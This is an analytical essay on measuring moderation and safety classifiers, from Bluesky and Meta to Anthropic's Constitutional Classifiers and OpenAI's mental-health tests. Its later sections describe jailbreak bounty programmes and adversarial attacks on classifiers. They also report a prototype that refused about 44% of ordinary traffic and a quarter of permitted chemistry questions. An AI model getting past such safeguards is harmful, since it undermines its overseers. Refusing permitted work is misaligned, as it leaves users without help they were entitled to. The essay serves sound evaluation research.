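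Recall also depended heavily on the kind of post. Ten of the 27 unsafe posts were of kinds that Bluesky's software looks for, mainly sexual and graphic images, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. The other 17 were of kinds it leaves to human moderators, such as insults and threats, and it had labelled none. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a recall of up to about 18%. Singh and colleagues point out that moderators usually see only what users report or the system brings up.

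Some of the 17 may be differences of opinion. The annotators rejected half of Bluesky's own "rude" labels, which suggests that they and Bluesky apply the label differently. The annotators also read replies without the surrounding conversation, and 96% of the posts that Bluesky labels "rude" are replies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a related study with several of the same authors and apparently the same annotated posts, reports that the two annotators at first disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they ended up calling unsafe. They settled 21 of the disagreements through discussion, and the third annotator decided the other ten.

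### Models that flag a quarter of random posts

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench to test whether general-purpose AI models that read text and images could do Bluesky's moderation. It has four sets of 1,000 posts each: random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled, "near-moderated" posts (the unlabelled posts most similar to labelled ones), and "safe" posts from sources such as news media, universities and governments.

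Bluesky's own recall on two of these sets follows directly from how the posts were selected. It is 1.00 on the labelled posts, which are the ones Bluesky caught, and 0 on the near-moderated posts, which are ones it missed. On the random posts it is 0.12, compared with 0.222 in the audit, probably because the comparison with the models leaves out videos. The published figures fit 3 unsafe posts caught out of 24, instead of 6 out of 27. With so few unsafe posts, catching three fewer is enough to nearly halve the recall.

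The annotators judged 34.6% of the near-moderated posts unsafe. This shows that Bluesky misses many unsafe posts that someone could find, but 34.6% isn't a miss rate, because nobody knows what share of all unsafe posts resembles a labelled one. Singh and colleagues made better use of a similar enriched sample by examining why unsafe images were missed. Among 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones, they found 36 unsafe images that both Bluesky and its published rules had missed. The image classifier had scored 22 of these high, but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it had detected something suggestive for which Bluesky had no rule.

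The AI models made the opposite mistake to Bluesky's when Majumdar and colleagues gave them short label definitions and examples of past decisions instead of the full policy. Humans flagged 2.4% of the random posts, but several models flagged between 20% and 55%. The rate depended on whether the examples were typical of each label or chosen for their similarity to the post in question. A model that flags far more posts than the humans can't agree with them on most of its flags. Suppose that Gemma 3, which flagged 28.1% with typical examples, caught every post that the humans flagged. In 1,000 posts that would be 24 correct flags out of 281, for a precision of 8.5%. If it missed any, its precision was lower still. The same division gives a ceiling for the others:

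| Model | Flagged, typical examples | Highest possible precision | Flagged, similar examples | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.1% | 8.5% | 55.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 | 23.1% | 10.4% | 49.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.8% | 11.0% | 33.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (reasoning version) | 20.9% | 11.5% | 38.9% | 6.2% |

None of this is visible on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Annotators judged 83.7% of those posts unsafe, so flagging nearly everything looks excellent, and nearly all the models flagged over 90% of them. A program that flagged every post would have an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91, while the best models in the study scored 0.92 or 0.93. Shieldstral, a small model built for safety classification, had a precision of 0.85 on the labelled posts and 0.07 on the random ones.

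Instructions made a large difference. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on random posts, and Gemma 4, an open model, reached 0.42 and 0.67. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that models can substantially outperform Bluesky's system, and Gemini's F1 was indeed 0.60 against Bluesky's 0.22. It is less clear that a network would accept the wrong flags in exchange for better detection. Gemma 4's figures imply about 22 wrong flags per 1,000 random posts, or around 80,000 a day across the some 3.7 million posts Bluesky's users write daily. With the same instructions, Gemma 4 flagged nothing in the "safe" set. Posts from newspapers and ministries are evidently much easier to clear than ordinary people's jokes and quarrels, so the "safe" set would have been a poor guide to false alarms.

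### Meta's proactive rate

On most networks, nobody outside the company can draw a random sample like this, so the public depends on what the company reports. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years published a "proactive rate". Meta's page *Proactive rate* defines it as the number of pieces of content the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by the total number it acted on.

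Both numbers count only content that Meta acted on and leave out what it missed. Suppose a network contains 20,000 hateful posts and removes 1,000 of them, including 970 that no one had reported. Its proactive rate is 97%, even though it missed 95% of the hateful posts. If it stopped responding to user reports, it would remove only the 970, and its proactive rate would rise to 100%.

This became a public dispute in October 2021, when newspapers used leaked internal documents to argue that Facebook's technology caught only a small share of the hate speech on the platform. Facebook (2021) replied in a post titled *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. It said that its systems now found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began reporting the figure. But it conceded that this proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and said that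 prevalence was the measure to watch. The concession is correct, so the 97% figure did not rebut the newspapers' claim about all the hate speech on Facebook.

The proactive rate can even fall because moderation has improved. A post that software removes by mistake raises the rate if nobody had reported it first. Meta said in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) that its software had become better at recognising things like jokes between friends. The company's actions against hate speech on Facebook fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in a quarter, and the proactive rate also fell.

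A change of policy can also move the proactive rate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company decided in January 2025 to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. That change would lower the proactive rate whatever happened to the amount of abuse. Social Media Today, a trade publication, noted a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying and harassment and concluded that more users were seeing violations. That is plausible, since someone has to see a post to report it, but the proactive rate can't establish it. Meta answered that prevalence had stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas.

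SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that Meta had also changed its rules, so the new figures probably didn't reflect what was happening on its platforms. The objection is fair, because a post that the rules no longer forbid drops out of the prevalence figure even if as many people see it as before. Meta could settle this by having reviewers label an old sample of posts and a new one under both sets of rules.

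Meta has also begun to publish its precision. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Like Bluesky's 0.837, these figures cover only content that the company acted on.

### Prevalence counts views

Meta measures prevalence on a sample of views, not of posts. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once, as Facebook (2019) explained in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*. Staff label the content in each sampled view, and the estimated prevalence is the share of views whose content breaks the rules. For much the same reason, Stark weighted search results by how often people had made each search.

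The Bluesky audit counted each post once, so its 2.7% is a share of posts and doesn't measure how many people saw them. Counting posts also ignores when labels were applied. Bluesky applied half of its "porn" labels within 5.5 seconds of the post, but the median "rude" label took 8.4 days. The audit counts a post labeled on the ninth day as caught, while a sample of views would count everyone who read it during the first eight days as having seen a violation.

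Views are clearly better for judging what users experience. But prevalence doesn't measure how good a filter is. Facebook gives four reasons why people see harmful content, and in two of them the company acted too late. Prevalence also falls if fewer people post hate speech, or if the feed shows it to fewer people. A drop of almost 50% is therefore good evidence that users saw less hate speech, as long as the labels are reliable, but much weaker evidence that the software caught more of it.

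Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says an outside advisory group found prevalence, the amount of content acted on and the proactive rate all to be reasonable measures. In 2022 the accounting firm EY examined the company's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Its opinion, printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), was that they were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under the specified criteria. The opinion covers whether Meta calculated its proactive rate as it said it would, but the rate still doesn't measure how much violating content Meta missed.

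### Looking harder at suspicious posts

A random sample of views contains few forbidden items. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where a violation is more likely, according to its definitions page *prevalence metric*. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this every day.

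Pinterest starts with every item that anyone saw that day. For each one it knows the number of views, *C*, and a risk score, *s*, from the models it uses for moderation. It combines them into a weight:

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

The settings ν and γ control how much views and risk, respectively, affect an item's chance of selection. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, that chance depends on views alone, and with both at 1, it depends on views times risk. The small number ε ensures that an item with a risk score of zero can still be selected. An item's chance of selection on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

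Pinterest then draws a fixed number of items with these chances, and a language model labels each one as violating (*Y* = 1) or not (*Y* = 0). The sample now contains far too many violations, so the last step undoes the distortion by dividing each item by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (*C* × *Y* / *p*) / sum of (*C* / *p*)

An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample is given a tenth of the weight. The risk score affects which items are sampled, but not how they are labelled. A less accurate score therefore makes the estimate noisier without biasing it towards the kinds of items the score rates highly.

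Dobi and colleagues report that violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples when the scores were used as when sampling was by views alone. The gain in accuracy can differ from this increase, as a small example shows.

Take a million posts, each seen once. A model gives 10,000 of them a high score, and 20% of those break the rules. Of the 990,000 with a low score, only 0.1% do. That makes 2,000 violations among the high-scored posts and 990 among the low-scored ones, and a prevalence of 0.299%. The network can afford 2,000 labels. In the simplest form of weighted sampling, known as stratified sampling, it decides how many labels to spend on each group, finds the share of violations in each, and adds the shares up in proportion to the size of the groups. If a group makes up a share *W* of all posts, has a violation rate *q* and receives *n* labels, then

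(standard error)² = sum over the groups of *W*² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *n*

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true prevalence, and the last column of the table gives it as a percentage of that prevalence.

| How the network spends 2,000 labels | High-scored posts | Low-scored posts | Violations it expects to find | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 1,980 | 6 | 41% |
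| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 201 | 33% |
| Best split | 227 | 1,773 | 47 | 26% |

The equal split finds more than thirty times as many violations as the simple random sample, but the error shrinks only from 41% to 33%. Nearly all of the 201 violations come from the high-scored group, where the network soon knows the rate well enough. The low-scored group accounts for 98% of the variance. Each low-scored post in the sample stands for 990 posts, and the network expects to find only one violation in the whole low-scored sample. It will find none about 37% of the time, and its estimate will then be near 2,000 violations instead of 2,990. If it finds two, the estimate will be near 3,980.

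The best split gives each group labels in proportion to *W* times the square root of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.004 for the high-scored group and 0.0313 for the low-scored one. Almost nine in ten labels therefore go to the low-scored group. This split finds fewer than a quarter as many violations as the equal split but gives a better estimate. The network doesn't know the two rates beforehand, so it would have to estimate them from an earlier sample. For a relative standard error of 10%, the network would need about 14,000 labels with the best split and 33,000 with a simple random sample.

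A network that labelled only high-scored posts would have the same problem as the Bluesky auditors with their 1,000 labelled posts. It would learn that 20% of those posts break the rules, but nothing about the other 990 violations. Reweighting can't fix this, because the formula divides by each post's chance of selection, which would be zero for low-scored posts. Meta says on its page that it doesn't sample every part of Facebook and Instagram for every type of violation, so the same limit applies to whatever it leaves out.

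Pinterest can afford large samples because a language model does the labelling. It labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, which Dobi and colleagues say is enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. They also say that its accuracy was within about 3% of that of human reviewers on items labelled by Pinterest's policy experts. For rare violations, though, even small labelling errors matter. The standard correction, which they take from Rogan and Gladen (1978), is

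true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *r* is the share of violating items that the labeller recognises and *f* is its false alarm rate. In the example above, a labeller with *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.5% would report a prevalence of 0.77%, more than double the true 0.30%. The formula recovers the right answer if the network knows that *f* is 0.5%. If the network believes *f* to be 0.7%, the corrected figure is 0.08%. Telling those two values of *f* apart takes several thousand permitted posts with labels that somebody trusts.

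Pinterest leaves the correction out of its main figure and monitors the labeller's two error rates instead. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company is also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports will reflect this. In those reports, a change of a tenth of a percentage point in a rare category could reflect a change in what users saw or the switch to the new labeller. Readers will be able to tell which only if Meta also publishes results from the old and new labellers on the same sample.

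## Language model classifiers measured on ordinary traffic and against attackers

A random sample of posts or views shows what people ordinarily come across. It reveals little about people who keep rewording a request until a filter lets it through, because a sample of any affordable size contains few of them. Developers of language models therefore also pay people to attack their classifiers. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested the same classifiers on a random sample and against attackers, and only the tests against attackers showed an improvement.

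### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a program to continue stories without injuring any character. A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences and writes a fourth, and a classifier scores the risk that a character is injured in the new sentence. If the score is above a threshold, the program discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. The fictional injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system would have to avoid every time, and people without special training could recognise these injuries.

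The training set had 166,210 story snippets. Only 2.4% of random snippets contain an injury, so Redwood searched for snippets likely to contain one and raised the share to 10%. Redwood then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which developers collect examples that fool a classifier and retrain it with those included. Contractors wrote the first batch by hand, a language model paraphrased it to make the second, and contractors wrote the third with an editing tool. The adversarial snippets replaced ordinary ones, so the training set stayed the same size.

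Ziegler and colleagues chose the strictest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories. Raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a score of 50% would mean equal quality, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay above 48%. Under this requirement, the program could reject any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That rate was tolerable because a story generator can write another sentence, but it would make a chatbot close to useless if it refused harmless requests as often.

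The table compares the classifier before adversarial training with the one that had all three rounds. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in 100,033 random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Contractor time per failure, no tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
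| Contractor time per failure, with tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training made no visible difference on random snippets, but that test could hardly have detected one, because halving the miss rate would have lowered the expected number of misses only from two to one. At 3 injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences, someone reading random ones at 30 seconds each would find an injury about once every 280 hours, while a contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes. Contractors produced failures so much faster that a doubling in their times could be detected.

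The two tests also cover different populations of text. Contractors could edit the opening sentences and the continuation, so they could submit text that the story generator would hardly ever write. Every snippet they submitted had to get past the classifier they were attacking, so that classifier's miss rate on those snippets is 100% by construction. Ziegler and colleagues sensibly used the contractors' snippets only to compare classifiers. The later classifiers caught more of the snippets that had fooled the earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so the earlier classifiers probably shared most of its weaknesses.

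Attackers also tend to produce borderline cases. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the random snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Labels matter in the random test too, because the labellers disagreed on 391 snippets while the final classifier missed only two. Ziegler and colleagues thought both of those misses were debatable, while one of the two misses before adversarial training clearly described a death.

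Redwood's researchers later said that their first announcement of the project had been too positive. They had wanted a system that never let an injury through, as far as they could tell, and they had fallen well short. After publication, one of them took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character clearly dies but which the classifier rated as 0.10% likely to contain an injury. They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, someone with a different style of attack would be slowed down much less.

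### Anthropic's prototype and its cheaper successor

False alarms from Redwood's classifier inconvenienced nobody because it did not protect a product, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paying users to consider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The main worry was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a single leaked answer is much less useful than such a method.

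Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten test questions with one jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports.

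The system that withstood these attacks also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, and the attackers' failure means little without that figure. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers for chemical weapons only, which raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. The paid attackers never worked on these improved classifiers. The abstract reports the 3,000 hours for an "early" system and the 0.38% for "enhanced" classifiers, but a hurried reader could easily think both figures describe the same system.

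That version was instead tested on thousands of synthetic attacks, which software built from known methods and aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The protected model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Developers can rerun such a test after every change, so it is good for comparing versions, but it can't show what a person would try next.

The share of attacks that succeed without classifiers varies greatly from one set of attacks to another. Sharma and colleagues kept only the synthetic prompts that worked on a model without safety training, but they did not filter the human attackers' prompts this way when they replayed a random tenth of them. A model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave a usable answer to about 14% of those human prompts, and a model trained only to be helpful did so for about 16%, so most of the prompts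 failed even without safety training. The prototype's classifiers reduced the success rate to 0.5%. That could be described as blocking 99.5% of human attacks, but about 86% already failed without classifiers.

Ordinary conversations are also used to set thresholds. A lower threshold flags more attacks but also more harmless requests, so two classifiers are comparable only if both have the same limit on false alarms. Sharma and colleagues limited the increase in false alarms to 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, with looser limits for single requests and for a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), mostly used a single limit, letting each classifier flag 0.1% of WildChat. At that setting,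 one system refused 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic and another 0.038%. Equal flag rates on WildChat, a convenient stand-in for production data, don't guarantee equal flag rates in the product.

### Why a flag rate isn't a false alarm rate

Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on production traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. They compare this with the first paper's 0.38%, which suggests a fall of almost 90%.

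The two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over the unprotected model, equal to 19 of 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article about the first paper, the increase was not statistically significant. It also depends on how much the rules forbid. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. The successor paper contains a fairer comparison, in which its own version of the older design refused 0.073%. The 0.05% rate is about a third lower, and two intermediate designs refused even less.

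Neither 0.05% nor 0.073% is a false alarm rate. A flag rate counts every flag, deserved or not. It is the denominator of the precision formula given earlier:

flag rate = π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*

where π is the prevalence of real misuse, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Traffic supplies the left side, and the right side has three unknowns. The table shows three situations that would all produce a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million exchanges, with a classifier that misses 10% of misuse.

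| Prevalence of misuse | Deserved flags per million | False alarms per million | Misuse missed per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 491 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 410 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

Nearly everyone the classifier stops is innocent in the first situation and guilty in the last. The flag rate can also fall because the classifier misses more misuse. Most of the prototype's flags must have been false positives, because nobody supposes that 44% of Claude's users want help with weapons of mass destruction. At a flag rate of 0.05%, real misuse could make up a large share of the flags. Reading 200 randomly chosen flagged exchanges would give that share, the classifier's precision, to within about seven percentage points, provided that the readers could distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

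The flag rate still shows that false alarms are rare overall, since they can't make up more than 0.05% of the traffic, whatever the prevalence. But they may affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues ran the improved chemical classifiers on two sets of exam questions, all of them permitted, so every flag was a false alarm. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26% of the graduate-level ones from GPQA. On real WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of requests in addition to the 3.6% that Claude had refused on its own. That 3.4% is nine times the average increase on Claude.ai.

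### Thirteen serious finds against two

The successor paper describes four systems that paid attackers tried to break. The oldest has separate classifiers for requests and replies, like the 2025 design. Another uses an "exchange classifier", which judges each reply together with the request that led to it. A third has two stages, sending all traffic through a small classifier and only the suspicious part through a larger one. In the newest system, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity screens traffic first and also contributes to the final score.

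Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability, here called a serious find, if it gets the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack queries | Serious finds | Finds per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
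| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Newest system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

These rates are not miss rates, because the denominator includes every query an active attacker sent, and the replayed prompts from 2025 suggest that most such queries would get nothing useful even from an unprotected model.

How good is the evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break? Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer serious finds per query (the rounded counts give 2.1). Suppose that the two systems are in truth equally easy to break and that every query has the same small, independent chance of success. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 finds had a 24.5% chance of landing on it. One would expect 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

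0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

A gap this large in this direction would arise by chance about one time in four. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from one-nineteenth as many finds for the exchange classifier to twice as many. The newest system had 1 find and the oldest had 13, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in seven by the same calculation.

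The difference from the oldest system is clearer when the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 22. But the choice to pool them comes after seeing the results, and it combines rounds that had different rules.

All these calculations overstate the evidence, because the queries are not independent. An attacker sends hundreds of variations on one idea, and they tend to fail together if the idea fails. In the newest round, people sent about 114 queries an hour. Someone who has found one serious jailbreak may find a second by changing the first. Suppose the 13 finds came from five people and the other two from one person. There would then be six independent successes instead of 15, and a split at least as favourable to the exchange classifier would arise by chance more than half the time. Counting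 successful attackers or distinct methods would be a better basis for the comparison than counting queries.

The number of queries also depends on things other than the classifier's strength. Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from participants whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who used the programme for free access to the model. With a stricter classifier, more participants exceed that threshold, which enlarges the denominator and lowers the rate of finds even if nobody's attack becomes less successful. For the two later systems, participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, so they had less reason to avoid queries with little chance of success, which also lowers the rate.

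For the later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. Practice material should make attackers more successful. Lower pay for partial jailbreaks could make attackers report fewer of them, even though a jailbreak that answers six of the eight questions counts as a serious find. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the oldest system to Sonnet 4.5 with the newest. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much in the comparison of the first two systems, because the earlier paper had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

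Other evidence comes from how many finds answered all eight questions at half detail. Four of the 13 against the oldest system did, compared with one of the two against the exchange classifier and none against the newest system. For the two-stage system, the only reported result is that no jailbreak answered all eight at a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. That standard is harder for an attacker to meet, so finding no such jailbreak is less impressive than finding none at half detail.

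### Hours until something breaks

Time is in some ways a better measure of an attacker's effort than the number of queries, because automated prompts are easier to waste than hours. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer every question, and 100 hours on the only one that did so against the exchange classifier. These times, like the number of jailbreaks found, suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to break. But the 100-hour figure comes from a single discovery, and discovery times leave out everyone who tried and failed.

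The newest system's only serious find took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to be shorter when there are more finds. If discovery times followed the same exponential distribution for every system, the quickest of 13 finds would take on average a thirteenth as long as a single find. The newest system would then probably have the longer minimum because it had only one find.

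Redwood avoided both problems by dividing all the time that contractors spent on a classifier, successful or not, by the number of failures they found. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest system and made one serious find, so the equivalent figure is 1,736 hours per serious find. The 95% interval for the true average runs from about 310 to about 69,000 hours, assuming that finds occur independently and at a constant rate, though the rate probably changes as attackers learn.

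The average time to find a failure also depends on who the attackers are and on their tools, rewards and feedback. Redwood's editing tool cut the time per failure from 44 minutes to 26 without any change to the classifier. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of its chemical weapons classifiers for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so conditions changed during the test.

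The public's one success in 3,700 hours is consistent with the earlier result, in which 4,720 hours produced no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to one per 1,570 hours. The prototype in the earlier test also refused far more, so some difference between the results would be expected anyway.

Anthropic points out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them as people found weaknesses. Real attackers, however, can take months, and they can use a jailbreak that someone else has published, which saves them almost all the time needed to find one. Some capable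 attackers also don't join bounty programmes. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

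## ChatGPT's compliance scores in conversations about suicide and mental health

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts send a tiny share of its messages, as attackers do, but they are seldom trying to get past a safeguard, so paid attackers are a poor stand-in for them. OpenAI has measured in several ways how its models answer these people. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, reports that unsatisfactory answers fell by 39% to 94%, depending on the topic and the method of measurement.

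The results cover suicide and self-harm, severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. For each area, OpenAI wrote a guide to desired and undesired replies and had outside experts review it.

### How rare the conversations are

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% contain signs of heightened emotional attachment. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The user shares are larger than the message shares because one person sends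 many messages. The three groups overlap, so adding their shares would count some users more than once.

These figures are uncertain because of the base-rate problem, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. A detector that missed every real case of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce the same estimate of 0.01%.

### Conversations chosen because models fail on them

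For each area, OpenAI also built a test of more than 1,000 conversations that were likely to draw a bad reply, and had language models grade the replies. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement published the same day, OpenAI says it built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns in both documents that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

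The table compares the hard-set results with OpenAI's estimates for real use and with the ratings of psychiatrists and psychologists. The third column is calculated from the second. For example, non-compliant replies about suicide fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction.

| Area | Compliant on the hard set | Fall in non-compliance, hard set | Fall in non-compliance, production | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians |
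|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-4o |

The last column's baseline is GPT-4o, an older model, rather than the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than that version did, the clinicians would find a smaller improvement even if they agreed with the automatic graders about every reply. The clinicians' samples were also fairly small, at 630, 677 and 507. If half of the 677 replies about psychosis and similar symptoms came from each model, and the clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval for the 39% improvement would run from about 23% to 51%.

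The gap between the hard sets and production is probably partly due to how OpenAI chose the conversations. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1,000 of the same 10,000 conversations, but only 300 of those are conversations where both fail. On a test made up of the old model's failures, non-compliance would fall from 100% to 30%, although the new model is no better overall. The addendum marks the tests for mental health and emotional reliance as new, and those are the two areas where the hard set shows a much larger gain than production. If the production estimates are even roughly right, though, selection doesn't account for all of the improvement.

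For suicide, the production figure also reflects changes besides the new model. OpenAI attributes the 65% to the new model and "additional safeguards", and it had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. Such changes can reduce bad answers in real use without affecting a test of the model alone.

Even on one topic, the score depends on which hard conversations are in the test. The October model scored 91% on the suicide set in the table and over 95% on a set of long conversations that OpenAI had also selected because they were likely to produce failures. The model scored 93.3% and 89.0% on two more self-harm tests in the addendum.

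### Why 9% and 99.99% both mislead

ChatGPT's 91% score means that 9% of the tested replies failed, but the share of suicidal users who get a bad answer could be higher or lower than that. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations about suicide is presumably lower. However, a user who gets many replies has many chances of a bad one. If each reply failed only 1% of the time, independently of the others, 26% of users who got 30 replies would get at least one bad answer.

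It's also unclear how serious the 9% of failures are, because OpenAI describes the hard-set scores in two ways. Its main report describes them as compliance with desired behaviour. The addendum gives what are evidently the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance, but describes them as measuring whether the model avoided disallowed content, which is a less demanding standard.

The opposite mistake is to infer the model's compliance from how common signs of psychosis or mania are, which only describes what users write. If 0.01% of messages show these signs, a model that answered all of those messages badly and every other message well would still have a compliance rate of 99.99% across all messages.

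Multiplying prevalence by the failure rate is only slightly better. For suicide, 0.05% of messages times a 9% failure rate gives 4.5 bad replies per 100,000 messages. This estimate is probably too high, because it applies the failure rate from the hardest conversations to all conversations with signs of suicidal thinking. It also assumes that the score on the hard test set has some stable relation to the failure rate in production.

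### A judge that is wrong once in a thousand

Nobody can read all of ChatGPT's traffic, so estimating how often its replies break the rules in production requires an automatic judge. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies break the rules and the judge catches 90% of them, giving 9 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990, that adds about 100 more. The measured rate is then about 109 per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate.

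Dobi and colleagues show that when violations are rare, false positives distort the measured rate far more than missed violations do. A judge with 90% recall can lower the rate by at most a tenth through the violations it misses, but false positives can raise it with no such limit. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in its own figures as suspect until staff have checked the posts behind it.

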